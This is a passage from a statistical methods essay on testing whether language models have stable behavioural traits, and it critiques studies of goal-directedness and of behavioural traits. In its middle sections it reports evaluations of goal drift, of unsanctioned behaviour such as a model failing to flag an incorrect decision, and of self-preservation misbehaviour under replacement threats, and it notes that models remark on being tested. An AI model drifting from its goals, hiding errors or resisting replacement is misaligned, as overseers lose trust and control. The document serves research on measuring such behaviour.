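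The bound must also allow for run error, which lowers the ICC just as it lowers the correlation between two tasks. If half the variance of each model's score on a task is run error, an underlying ICC of 0.1 appears as 0.05. A researcher who ignored this could reject a real trait because they ran each task too few times.

### Power from the F-test

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per task, and each cell holds the average of a model's runs on a task. The *F-test* uses the ratio F, which is the mean square for models divided by the residual mean square. The mean square for models is the variance of the models' averages multiplied by the number of tasks. The residual mean square measures the variation left in the cells after the researcher removes the model and task averages.

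Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, give the expected values for participants scored by several raters, and the same arithmetic applies to models and tasks. If M is the variance of the models' general levels, S is the residual variance and k is the number of tasks, the mean square for models has an expected value of k × M + S, and the residual mean square has an expected value of S. Since the ICC is M / (M + S), the ratio of the expected values is

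1 + k × ICC / (1 − ICC)

In a study of eight models and four tasks, if the ICC is zero, F follows an F distribution with 8 − 1 = 7 and 7 × 3 = 21 degrees of freedom. It exceeds 2.49 in 5% of such studies, so a result above 2.49 is significant at the 5% level. If the ICC is 0.3, F values from that distribution are multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 2.71. F then exceeds 2.49 whenever the value before multiplication exceeds 2.49 / 2.71 = 0.92, which happens about 51% of the time.

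With 12 tasks, the degrees of freedom are 7 and 77, the threshold is 2.13, and the factor is 6.14. The unstretched value therefore has to exceed only 2.13/6.14, or about 0.35, so the power is about 93%.

These sample sizes are far smaller than the 85 models needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 between two tasks, because the F-test combines all 66 pairs formed by the 12 tasks. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores and independent models. If the eight models come from three companies, the effective number may be closer to three, and the power will be much lower.

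A significant F shows only that the models differ in their average over these tasks, and several of the six explanations predict such a difference. Suppose 12 tasks measure two unrelated narrow traits, six tasks each, and tasks correlate at 0.6 within each group and at zero between groups. Thirty of the 66 pairs have a correlation of 0.6, so the mean correlation is 0.27. The F-test would usually be significant even though no general trait exists, so the researcher also needs the more specific comparisons, such as correlations within and between groups of tasks, or among models of similar capability.

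### What a study can rule out

Now suppose that the eight models on four tasks show no consistency, with F = 1. If the ICC were zero, F would fall below 0.225 in only 2.5% of studies. The observed F is 4.45 times that value, so the data are compatible with a stretching factor of up to 4.45. Setting 1 + 4 × ICC / (1 − ICC) equal to 4.45 gives an ICC of 0.46, the highest value that remains plausible.

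This is the upper end of the 95% interval. A study that found no sign of a trait could not rule out a trait strong enough to make any two tasks correlate at 0.46. With 12 tasks, the largest plausible factor is 4.23 and the upper limit on that correlation falls to 0.21. With 80 independent models and 12 tasks, the factor is 1.42 and the limit is 0.03.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to decide whether to reject a trait. The test assumes that the effect is at least as large as a chosen bound, and they reject the trait if the data provide enough evidence against that assumption. For a correlation, both ends of the 90% confidence interval must lie inside a chosen range around zero. An ICC defined as a share of variance cannot be negative, so only the upper end of its interval has to be below the bound.

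The 90% interval is narrower than the 95% one, so the limits at F = 1 become 0.38 for eight models on four tasks, 0.16 for eight models on 12 tasks, and 0.03 for 80 models on 12 tasks. With a bound of 0.1, only the study with 80 models could reject the trait at F = 1.

Rejecting a trait needs its own power calculation, because F will not be exactly 1 even if the true ICC is zero. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Cassese and colleagues, 2025) defines power for showing that an ICC is high enough as the probability that its lower confidence limit exceeds a preset value. For rejection, the researcher instead calculates the probability that the upper limit falls below a preset bound.

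With eight models on 12 tasks and a bound of 0.1, the test succeeds only if F is below 0.71. If the true ICC is zero, that happens in about a third of studies. The next table gives approximate figures for several designs, all with independent models.

| Models | Tasks | Power if ICC is 0.1 | Power if ICC is 0.3 | Upper end of 95% interval if F = 1 | Chance of ruling out 0.1 if ICC is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
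| 8 | 4 | 16% | 51% | 0.46 | 12% |
| 8 | 12 | 50% | 93% | 0.21 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 27% | 85% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 20 | 12 | 82% | over 99% | 0.09 | 76% |
| 80 | 12 | over 99% | over 99% | 0.03 | over 99% |

A study with eight models and 12 tasks is good at detecting a moderate trait but poor at ruling out a weak one. With a bound of 0.1, a study with about 22 independent models and 12 tasks would have at least an 80% chance of success at both.

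If neither test succeeds, the researcher should report the study as inconclusive. Both can also succeed, which means the consistency is real but smaller than the researcher cares about. A successful equivalence test rejects a general trait across these tasks but not if-then profiles, because models with stable but different profiles can also produce an F near 1.

### Simulating the design

The F-test formulas assume normally distributed scores, which is unrealistic for a behaviour that most models show in 2% of runs. Researchers can simulate the study instead. Liljequist and colleagues explain how to do this for ICCs. A program draws each part of a score at random from a distribution with a chosen variance, adds the parts to get each score in a table, analyses the table and repeats this many times.

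For eight models on four tasks with an ICC of 0.3, the program draws eight model terms with a variance of 0.3, four task terms, and 32 residual terms with a variance of 0.7. It then calculates F and records whether F exceeds 2.49. After 10,000 repetitions, the share of significant results should be close to 51%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The share should be close to 5% when the model variance is set to zero. These two checks show that the program works before the researcher makes it more realistic.

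The realistic version replaces the normally distributed scores with simulated runs. The program converts each model's tendency on each task into a probability and draws as many runs as the budget allows. Models from the same company share part of their model term. The program then applies the researcher's exact planned analysis, including any rule for leaving out tasks on which no model showed the behaviour.

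Researchers should simulate the rival explanations too. If the simulation includes company style but no individual trait, the share of simulated studies that report a trait is the false-positive rate under that explanation. A high rate means the design needs more companies or a different analysis.

A simulation estimates how a design would perform under assumed variances, so its results are only as good as those assumptions. The variances should come from a pilot or a published study, and it is better to test a range of values than a single guess. The researcher should publish the values and the program before collecting the main data. Simulated scores must never replace missing scores in the real data. Any statement about power should include the assumption behind it, as in "the design has 80% power if the ICC is 0.1".

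### Behaviour that never appears

If a behaviour does not appear in any run, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better method asks how common the behaviour could be and still go unseen. If it occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of missing it in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N

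With 100 runs, the limit is about 3%. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) used a simulated investment fund to study *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. The agent's lasting goal was to minimise its portfolio's carbon emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, and then return to the lasting goal. They scored drift through actions by comparing the share of its budget that the agent invested in low-emission companies with the share in a run without the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero in all 240 runs.

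These 240 runs cover 12 conditions, with 20 runs in each. The profit phase had six lengths, from 2 to 64 steps, each tested with and without messages urging the agent to keep pursuing profit. For the hardest condition alone, 20 runs without drift give an upper limit of 14% on the rate of drift. If all 240 runs are independent, pooling them gives an upper limit of 1.2%, but that limit could apply only to the average over an equal mix of the 12 conditions.

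The 20 runs in each condition also continued the same recorded profit phase, which the researchers reused to reduce variation, so there were at most 12 different openings. If drift depended entirely on the opening, the study would contain at most 12 observations and the limit would be 22% or more. The effective number of observations is probably between the number of openings and the number of runs. But the opening does matter, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes drifted through its actions when it continued profit phases recorded from GPT-4o mini.

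The score of zero also does not extend to other measures of drift or other instructions. In the hardest conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes failed to sell high-emission shares, which Arike and colleagues score separately as drift through inaction. In another experiment, its goal was to maximise profit, its instructions were less emphatic, and messages urged it to cut emissions. Its drift score was then above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

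*Propensity Inference* shows even more clearly why adding runs cannot replace adding tasks. GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 5,309 runs across ten of the 11 environments. For that mix of runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the rate of such behaviour. Yet in the remaining environment, where the model had to compile a review and flag an incorrect automated decision, it failed to do so in 678 of 2,248 runs, or 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that confusion about the task may explain some of these failures. If the ten environments were a random sample of situations, the behaviour could still appear in up to 26% of situations.

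Zeros also make it hard to compare models. If two models never show a behaviour in 300 runs each, both could have a rate of zero, or one could have a rate of 0.9%. This is another reason to choose tasks in which at least some models show the behaviour fairly often.

### Circular analysis

Researchers who see no cases of a behaviour often change the task until it appears. Järviniemi and colleagues had to do this because their first environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and some environments took about a dozen modifications. Changing the task this way is acceptable for showing that a behaviour is possible, but it can bias any later analysis of the behaviour's causes. The researchers call this problem *circular analysis*.

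Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, whether or not the prompt threatens to replace it. A researcher writes 12 versions of a prompt with a threat and tries each 50 times. There is about a 62% chance that the model misbehaves in three or more runs of at least one version, a rate of at least 6%. If the researcher then keeps that version, removes the threat and runs the new prompt 50 times, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%, and the threat will appear to have caused the difference.

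Running both prompts again would expose this error, since the rate with the threat would fall as well. But it would not correct for a subtler bias. The researcher may have found wording that does raise the rate, but only in combination with the threat it was tuned for. Removing the threat would then lower the rate, but the drop would be weak evidence about self-preservation because any other change to the prompt might lower the rate too.

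Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. They tested each modification on randomly chosen combinations of the 12 factors and looked for changes that raised the average rate over all of them. They also chose the models for each test at random, to avoid tuning the environments to one model. This second precaution is especially important in a study of traits, because tasks tuned to make one model misbehave will make that model look worse than the others.

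The safeguards were imperfect because the researchers sampled some conditions more often than others. For instance, 75% of samples contained a conflict between the model's goals and people's. Modifications that worked under those conditions were more likely to be kept, which could exaggerate the effect of goal conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues judge this a minor problem. They are less sure that the results carry over to ordinary use, because all the environments were still selected to bring out unsanctioned behaviour.

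### Comparing conditions and comparing models

Järviniemi and colleagues found that strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of unsanctioned behaviour. When goal instructions or goal conflicts had a large effect in a single model and environment, they increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time, as expected. The researchers take this as evidence of a general propensity in language models. As with the blocks study, an effect that most models share does not show that one model has more of the propensity than another.

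The researchers are more confident in their findings about individual models than in their comparisons between models. Within each model, they assigned conditions at random, so a difference between conditions has few explanations besides the factor they changed. They could not randomly assign training or capability to models. Models differ in both, and in how often they misbehave and how readily they recognise a test, and any of these differences could explain why two models respond differently to the same change.

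The clearest trend was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, with particularly large effects in three recent Claude models. Much of the effect came from one environment, in which a user asked the model to send an urgent email about buying computer chips. When there was a conflict, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. Asking counted as unsanctioned behavior, but it may have been a reasonable response to a tense situation. The same Claude models also remarked most often that they might be in a test.

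The comparison across capability levels used four groups of five or six models each, from four companies in total. In a separate analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how much of each model's behaviour strategic factors explained. They showed results for only 17 of the 23 models, because the data for the other six were so inconclusive that the estimates mostly reflected the assumptions of the statistical method.

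The 11 environments were also related, since they came from only six basic scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues gave each variant less weight, so that three versions of one scenario counted as about 1.7 scenarios. They call this approach somewhat unprincipled and suggest it would be better to treat a model's sensitivity in each environment as a sample from its general sensitivity. Thousands of runs in one environment would then count as a single data point. They did not use this method because they would have needed many more environments to get precise results.

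The F-test gives a rough estimate of how much power a study loses when its models or environments are related. With 23 independent models and 11 independent environments, a study would have over 99% power to detect an ICC of 0.3. If models from the same company were all alike, and so were versions of the same scenario, the study would effectively have four independent models and six independent environments. Its power would then be about 46%, even with more than 600,000 samples.

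## Checking the 2025 study of goal-directedness in eight models

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on tasks with building blocks and concluded that goal-directedness seems to be an "intrinsic and somewhat task-independent property of models". Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking itself is out of date. The study is still worth checking closely because Everitt and colleagues tried to separate a disposition from capability, and because other researchers have since cited it as evidence that the disposition carries over between tasks.

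### How the score works

The score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-capability return − random return)

The *return* is the task's measure of success, here the height of a tower in centimetres. The random return is what a player would get by choosing at random. A score of 1 means the model used its capabilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's capabilities.

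Nobody can observe the full-capability return directly, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks, tested the model on each one separately and simulated the result of combining them. In *Information Gathering*, for example, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements. The researchers measured the model's errors in a separate Height Estimation test, where it only has to estimate the height of one block. The simulation adds one of these errors to each block's true height, picks the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights and records their true combined height. The full-capability return is the average of these combined heights over 10,000 rounds.

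In *Cognitive Effort*, the model knows the heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. In *Plan and Execute*, it must also build the towers. Each of its actions has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status message has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The *Combined* task is the same except that the model has to measure the blocks first. The four tasks draw on five subtasks:

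| Subtask | Information Gathering | Cognitive Effort | Plan and Execute | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a height | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| List possible arrangements | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Work out an arrangement's height | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Pick the best arrangement | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Build a given arrangement | | | ✓ | ✓ |

### Are there enough runs?

The researchers tested three models from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet). Each model attempted every task and subtask 90 times, 30 each with three, four and five blocks. That makes 2,880 runs of the four main tasks before exclusions.

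This is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. Suppose a model measures perfectly but picks the second-best pair of blocks in a fifth of its Information Gathering runs. Its score would average about 0.88 over the three block counts, with a 95% margin of roughly 7 points. A model at 95% would therefore be clearly distinguishable from one at 70%, but two models 5 points apart could easily swap ranks if the study were repeated.

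Many of the scores may have been that close. A commenter in *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, called the measure mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. Everitt and colleagues note that several models were fully goal-directed on the Cognitive Effort task, so it could not rank those models.

The researchers excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Smaller models occasionally failed this way, and larger ones rarely did. If a model scored 0.9 on the 24 of 30 runs it finished, counting the other six as random play would lower its score from 0.9 to 0.72. Excluding these runs is defensible because failing to finish may show a lack of skill rather than a lack of goal-directedness, but the paper should have reported how many were excluded for each model. The results for each task also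 omit models that misunderstood it. Cognitive Effort is the only one of the four tasks that the paper says all eight models completed.

### A ratio with a small denominator

The score becomes unstable when a model that fully uses its capabilities would do little better than random play. With three blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high, the two tallest add up to 16.25 centimetres on average and a random pair to 15, so perfect play gains only 1.25 centimetres. The gain rises to 2 centimetres with four blocks and 2.5 with five. Losing a quarter of a centimetre therefore lowers a perfect measurer's score by 20 points with three blocks but only 10 with five. In the example with a margin of 7 points, the three-block runs contribute about 70% of the variance.

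Three blocks also make Cognitive Effort very easy. Any two blocks together are at least as high as the third, so the best arrangement always puts the tallest block on its own. A model that applies this rule can answer without comparing arrangements.

Errors in the capability estimate matter as much as errors in the actual return. Suppose random play reaches 7.5 centimetres, the model reaches 8.5 and its full capability would reach 8.75. The score is (8.5 − 7.5)/(8.75 − 7.5) = 0.80. If the subtask tests gave a full-capability estimate of 8.6 centimetres instead, the score would rise to (8.5 − 7.5)/(8.6 − 7.5) = 0.91.

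The published confidence intervals probably understate this uncertainty. They come from resampling the observed and simulated returns, but all 10,000 simulated returns derive from about 30 runs of each subtask per block count. Resampling the simulations doesn't measure how much the capability estimate would change with a different set of runs.

The formula is undefined when an agent's best performance is the same as its random performance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a stone placed in a maze with some cheese. The stone cannot move, so its random behaviour is also its best behaviour, and under some definitions it is unclear whether it is pursuing the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for capability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory mitigate such problems. This adjustment does stop the stone from counting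 as fully goal-directed, but only because its score becomes 0/0. A real model that is nearly incapable of a task comes close to this case, so its score is mostly noise.

### What the claim of consistency rests on

The main evidence is a chart of the scores on the four tasks, in which the order of the models "remains roughly the same". Neither the main text nor the appendices give a coefficient of agreement.

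The charts make the agreement look a little stronger than it is. Every chart lists the models in ascending order of Cognitive Effort score, and results on the other tasks determine the order of any models that tie. If three models tied, the order of three of the 28 pairs would come from the same results that are then used to confirm it.

Two further measures, which do not use the ratio, partly support the claim. In one, a tower collapses before the model has finished stacking 15 blocks, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild matched the ordering except for the Gemini models, a large exception because 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one of them. The published example of a model giving up comes from a batch of five runs in September 2024 and shows a version of GPT-4 that is not among the eight models. The measure therefore may not have used the same models and number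 of runs as the main tasks.

The other measure is the number of readings a model takes in the Height Estimation test. The median matched the ordering for every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the mean showed a much weaker trend. Everitt and colleagues chose the median because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating an action. That is a good reason, but the choice also favours their conclusion.

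### Measuring the agreement with Kendall's W

*Kendall's W* is a standard measure of how far several rankings agree. The researcher ranks the models on each task, adds up each model's ranks and calculates

W = 12 × S / (k² × (n³ − n))

Here k is the number of tasks, n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. W is 1 if the models rank in the same order on every task and 0 if all the totals are equal. With four tasks and eight models, the average total is 18 and the formula reduces to S/672.

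Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Kendall's coefficients for Attribute Agreement Analysis* tests whether the agreement could be due to chance by multiplying W by k(n − 1), which is 28 here, and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution. With seven degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 14.07, so W must exceed about 0.50 to be significant. SPSS Tutorials' *Kendall’s Concordance Coefficient W is a number between 0 and 1* gives the average rank correlation between tasks as (kW − 1)/(k − 1), so a W of 0.50 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.33.

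The threshold hardly changes if two models are missing. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test*, a table for an equivalent test, lists a critical value of 10.29 for six models and four tasks. Dividing this by 4 × 5 gives a W of 0.51.

The study could therefore detect a strong common ordering. If the models were independent and the true correlation between tasks averaged 0.5, a study of this size would detect it about four times in five, but it would miss a correlation of 0.3 about half the time. If the orderings are as similar as Everitt and colleagues describe, W is probably above 0.5. Readers cannot calculate W reliably, because the scores appear only as bars in a chart. A table of the 32 scores, one for each model on each task, would have let them do so.

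### What a common ordering cannot tell apart

A significant W does not mean that all four tasks agree. In this invented example, the three tasks that involve arranging blocks rank the models identically, while Information Gathering has a correlation of exactly zero with them:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on each of the three arranging tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
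| Rank on Information Gathering | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 27 | 31 |

S is 420, so W is 0.625, well above the threshold. The four tasks would then be equivalent to two, and a model's score on one would not help predict its score on the other.

Three of the real tasks share the same planning subtasks, which can create agreement without a common disposition. If a confusing prompt makes a model do badly when it lists arrangements, its estimated capability falls in Cognitive Effort, Plan and Execute and the Combined task, so its estimated goal-directedness rises in all three. Only two of the six pairs of tasks have no subtask in common: Information Gathering with Cognitive Effort, and Information Gathering with Plan and Execute. These two comparisons matter most, but with eight models a single correlation has a very wide confidence interval.

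The score can also miss a disposition that affects everything a model does. A model that takes only one reading per block in both the Height Estimation test and the full task would score about 1, because its carelessness lowers both its estimated capability and its return. The reverse happened with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which received lower scores because they were excellent at building a given arrangement when this was their only job but no better than other models in Plan and Execute. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. Counting readings in the Height Estimation test would expose the careless model.

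A preference for short answers might produce the same ordering. As the researchers point out, developers may have trained models to limit the length of their output and finish tasks promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model with a strong preference for short answers would measure less and consider fewer arrangements, and so do worse on all four tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the general problem with a tennis match, where observers cannot easily distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of winning in under a certain number of minutes. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A possible preference for short answers does not require so strong a conclusion, since researchers could vary the penalty for extra steps and see whether the ordering changes.

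Company style could also produce a high W. If every task ranked the three companies in the same order but ranked the models within each company at random, W would still average 0.92. The real results did not follow company lines this closely, as the three most goal-directed models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came from two companies.

General capability is harder to exclude. The models' raw performance followed the ordering only weakly, which counts against a simple capability explanation, but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong link. The subtask tests may also miss the skill of combining the steps. In one published run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured the blocks well enough but made a planning error. It estimated the heights of three blocks at 6, 8 and 6 centimetres, reasoned that each tower should be about 10 centimetres high,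 and decided to pair the 8-centimetre block with one of the others. The lower tower would then be 6 centimetres high, whereas putting the 8-centimetre block on its own would have made it 8.

In the separate test of picking an arrangement, the prompt lists the options with the height of the lower tower in each, so the model only has to find the largest number. Gemini 1.5 Flash did this correctly in a published run with five blocks. Its failure in the full task could mean that it did not try hard enough or that it could not work out the comparison without the list, and both count as a lack of goal-directedness in the score. Everitt and colleagues report that models nearly always had the right general approach, but Gemini 1.5 Flash had it too and still failed.

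The study's best evidence that effort matters comes from changing the instructions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its Information Gathering results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below its estimated capability. The experiment suggests that motivation affects performance on this task, at least in this model, but not that it explains the differences between the eight models.

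### Hundreds of tasks

Everitt and colleagues say that goal-directedness should ideally be measured on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains before anyone treats it as a robust construct with predictive power. That passage is much more cautious than the claim that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property.

Using more tasks would make the average more reliable. Even if tasks correlated at only 0.1, an average over 200 of them would have a reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.31 for an average over four. Using tens of domains would also reduce the overlap between subtasks. But the method works only when a task divides cleanly into subtasks whose results predict the result of the whole, as the commenter in *GDM paper* points out, and few realistic tasks do. Even with 200 tasks, company style and capability would remain possible explanations for the results, because the study covers only eight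 models from three companies.

### The grid-world study of 2026

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, address the problem of capability by examining what a model's internal representations appear to encode about its surroundings, rather than by estimating capability from separate subtasks. They tested one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. They showed it the whole grid, and it chose one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids.

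On average, 97% of the agent's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The estimated effects were small, but the researchers did not run an equivalence test, and all of these changes produce variants of one task.

The model was less consistent when the grid contained a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one passed the key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. They also report that success fell from 75.5% without the key to 71.4% with it, but with about 100 pairs of runs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

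The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and it identified roughly 70–75% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures of goal-directedness may therefore be sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. Everitt and colleagues could distinguish such moves from real failures of goal-directedness only indirectly.

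The evidence for this interpretation is incomplete. Overall, the real grid still predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did (about 87% compared with 82.5%). Replacing the activity in a single layer of the model with activity from a different grid never changed its move in 456 attempts, while replacing it in all layers at once always did. The network can reconstruct a map from one layer, but it is unclear whether the model uses that map to choose its moves.

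Arghal and colleagues had also planned to hide parts of the grid, which would have made the model gather information. But both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1 kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends. The researchers dropped the plan because they could not tell whether this came from a lack of skill or a lack of goal-directedness. Most of the eight models in the blocks study also fell short at gathering information.

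Arghal and colleagues cite the blocks study as showing that goal-directedness "generalises across tasks", which is stronger than the study's own wording. Their own experiment cannot test this claim because it uses only one model, and the test requires checking whether several models rank similarly on different tasks.

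## Checking the 2026 study of behavioural traits in 80 models

The blocks study built four tasks and ran eight models on them. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead took 345,667 trajectories that 21 benchmarks had already published and searched them for habits that distinguish one model from another. They conclude that models have behavioural traits that are stable across tasks and harnesses.

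### From public records to comparable scores

The researchers first excluded about 48% of the trajectories. Many came from models outside the target group, such as specialised fine-tuned versions, and others contained only a result or fewer than five steps. Each model also had to appear in at least two of 12 task types, such as dialogue, web browsing and software engineering. The researchers then drew at most 30 trajectories from each remaining combination of model, task type and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses, though the table of final scores lists only 78 models.

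Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, supplies 14,296 of the trajectories in this sample, or 51%, although Zhao and colleagues say that no single source dominates it. The researchers divided the benchmark among six of their 12 task types, so a correlation between "security" and "science" may largely be a correlation between two parts of one benchmark.

To make models comparable, the researchers fitted this sum to each feature of behaviour and subtracted the estimated task and harness effects:

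feature = mean + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

This works only if different models share harnesses. Banerjee and Raichura (2026) found in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* that three commercial models behaved far more consistently across coding tasks than three Llama models. They acknowledge that the harness could explain the gap, because all three Llama models ran in the same one.

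The correction also assumes that a harness changes every model's behaviour by the same amount. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Terminus 2, the harness released with Terminal-Bench, prompts models for a "plan" field in every response. Suppose model A normally states a plan in 80% of steps and model B in 20%, and both do so in 95% when prompted. Subtracting the average effect of 45 points gives both models 50%, which is 30 points too low for A and 30 too high for B.

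Instructions affect models unequally. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, gave two Gemma models the same instruction about suggesting next steps. The requested behaviour rose by 45 percentage points in the larger model and 22 in the smaller.

### Three filters

The researchers started with 318 features. Of these, 107 are linguistic and come from a program that counts words by category, such as the share of words that are pronouns. The other 211 are functional and describe what the agent does. The model GPT-OSS-120B labelled 947,383 steps with categories such as planning, reasoning and executing. The functional features measure how often each category occurs, at what stage, and what follows it.

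Each feature then had to pass three filters:

| Filter | What it measures | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | Whether two random halves of a model's trajectories on one task type agree | 0.7 | 179 |
| Cross-task correlation | Whether models rank similarly on different task types, averaged over pairs of types | 0.3 | 118 |
| ICC by model | The share of variance between trajectories that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

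The cross-task threshold comes from the 0.30 benchmark in research on people. Of the 107 linguistic features, 48 passed all three filters, compared with 31 of the 211 functional features.

Among the features that passed, split-half reliability was typically above 0.9, cross-task correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and ICCs ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. Four examples show how far the three can diverge:

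| Feature | Split-half | Cross-task | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "we" | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of planning labels | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Share of reflection labels | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Share of retrieval labels | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

These values are compatible because the ICC describes single trajectories, while the other two figures describe averages. For planning, suppose that the model component makes up 24% of the variance, the model-by-task component 20% and run error 56%, and that each average covers 30 trajectories. (Run error here includes differences between individual tasks of the same type.) Then:

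ICC = 24 / (24 + 20 + 56) = 0.24

cross-task correlation = 24 / (24 + 20 + 56/30) = 0.52

split-half reliability = (24 + 20) / (24 + 20 + 56/30) = 0.96

All three match the published figures. One trajectory is therefore a poor measure of how much a model plans, but 30 trajectories from one task type give a precise average for that type. Almost half of what that average measures is specific to the task type. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a model's average would have a reliability of 0.93 over 12 task types, but 0.68 for a model that appears in only two.

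### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues ran separate factor analyses on the functional and linguistic features, with one row per model. Parallel analysis kept two functional factors, planful and deliberate, and four linguistic ones. The last two columns give each factor's correlation with task success and with release date.

| Factor | What a model with a high score does | Success | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
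| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Writes as if to a partner, with words such as "we" and "please" | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with positive interjections | −0.20 | −0.53 |
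| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Some trait names are broader than what the features measure. For example, a model can score high on "responsible" by being polite, whether or not it acts responsibly.

The planful factor is also weak evidence that separate habits share a cause, because it mostly measures how often a model states plans. Of the 20 features with positive loadings of at least 0.40, ten count the planning label in different places, such as early in the trajectory, late in it, or right after a step of evaluation. A model that often states plans will score high on all ten almost by definition, so these features would form a factor in any group of models that differ in how often they plan.

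### How many features would pass by chance?

Zhao and colleagues selected features for consistency before they looked for factors, so the consistency of the factors is not independent evidence. Some of the 318 candidate features could have passed by chance. A label-shuffling test would show how many, but they do not report one.

In this test, the researcher would group each model's trajectories from one task type and harness into a block, then randomly reassign the blocks among the models tested on the same type in the same harness. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's coding runs might be labelled as GPT-5.1's, and its dialogue runs as Kimi K3's. Behaviour within each block would stay as stable as before, but any real link between a model's behaviour on different task types would disappear. The researcher would then rerun the correction and all three filters, count the features that pass, and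 repeat the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times.

Luck could explain few of the 79 features if the shuffled data rarely gave more than five passing features, but most of them if the shuffled data often gave 60. The full range of counts matters because many features are near copies of one another and will tend to pass or fail together.

Individual correlations in this study can be very imprecise, because two task types needed only four models in common to be correlated. With four models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from −0.85 to 0.99. Tasks that involve operating a graphical interface came from a benchmark with six models, and with six the same correlation has an interval from −0.41 to 0.95.

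The average correlation over many pairs varies much less than a single correlation. Twelve task types form 66 pairs. If each pair shared only four unrelated models and every true correlation were zero, a single correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.58, but the average of all 66 would have one of about 0.07. A feature's average would then have to be more than four standard deviations above zero to reach 0.3. Even with only 20 usable pairs, about 1% of features would pass. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why 118 of 179 features passed the second filter. However, this calculation assumes that the models are independent, and shuffling would test the result under more realistic conditions.

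### Which labelling errors average out

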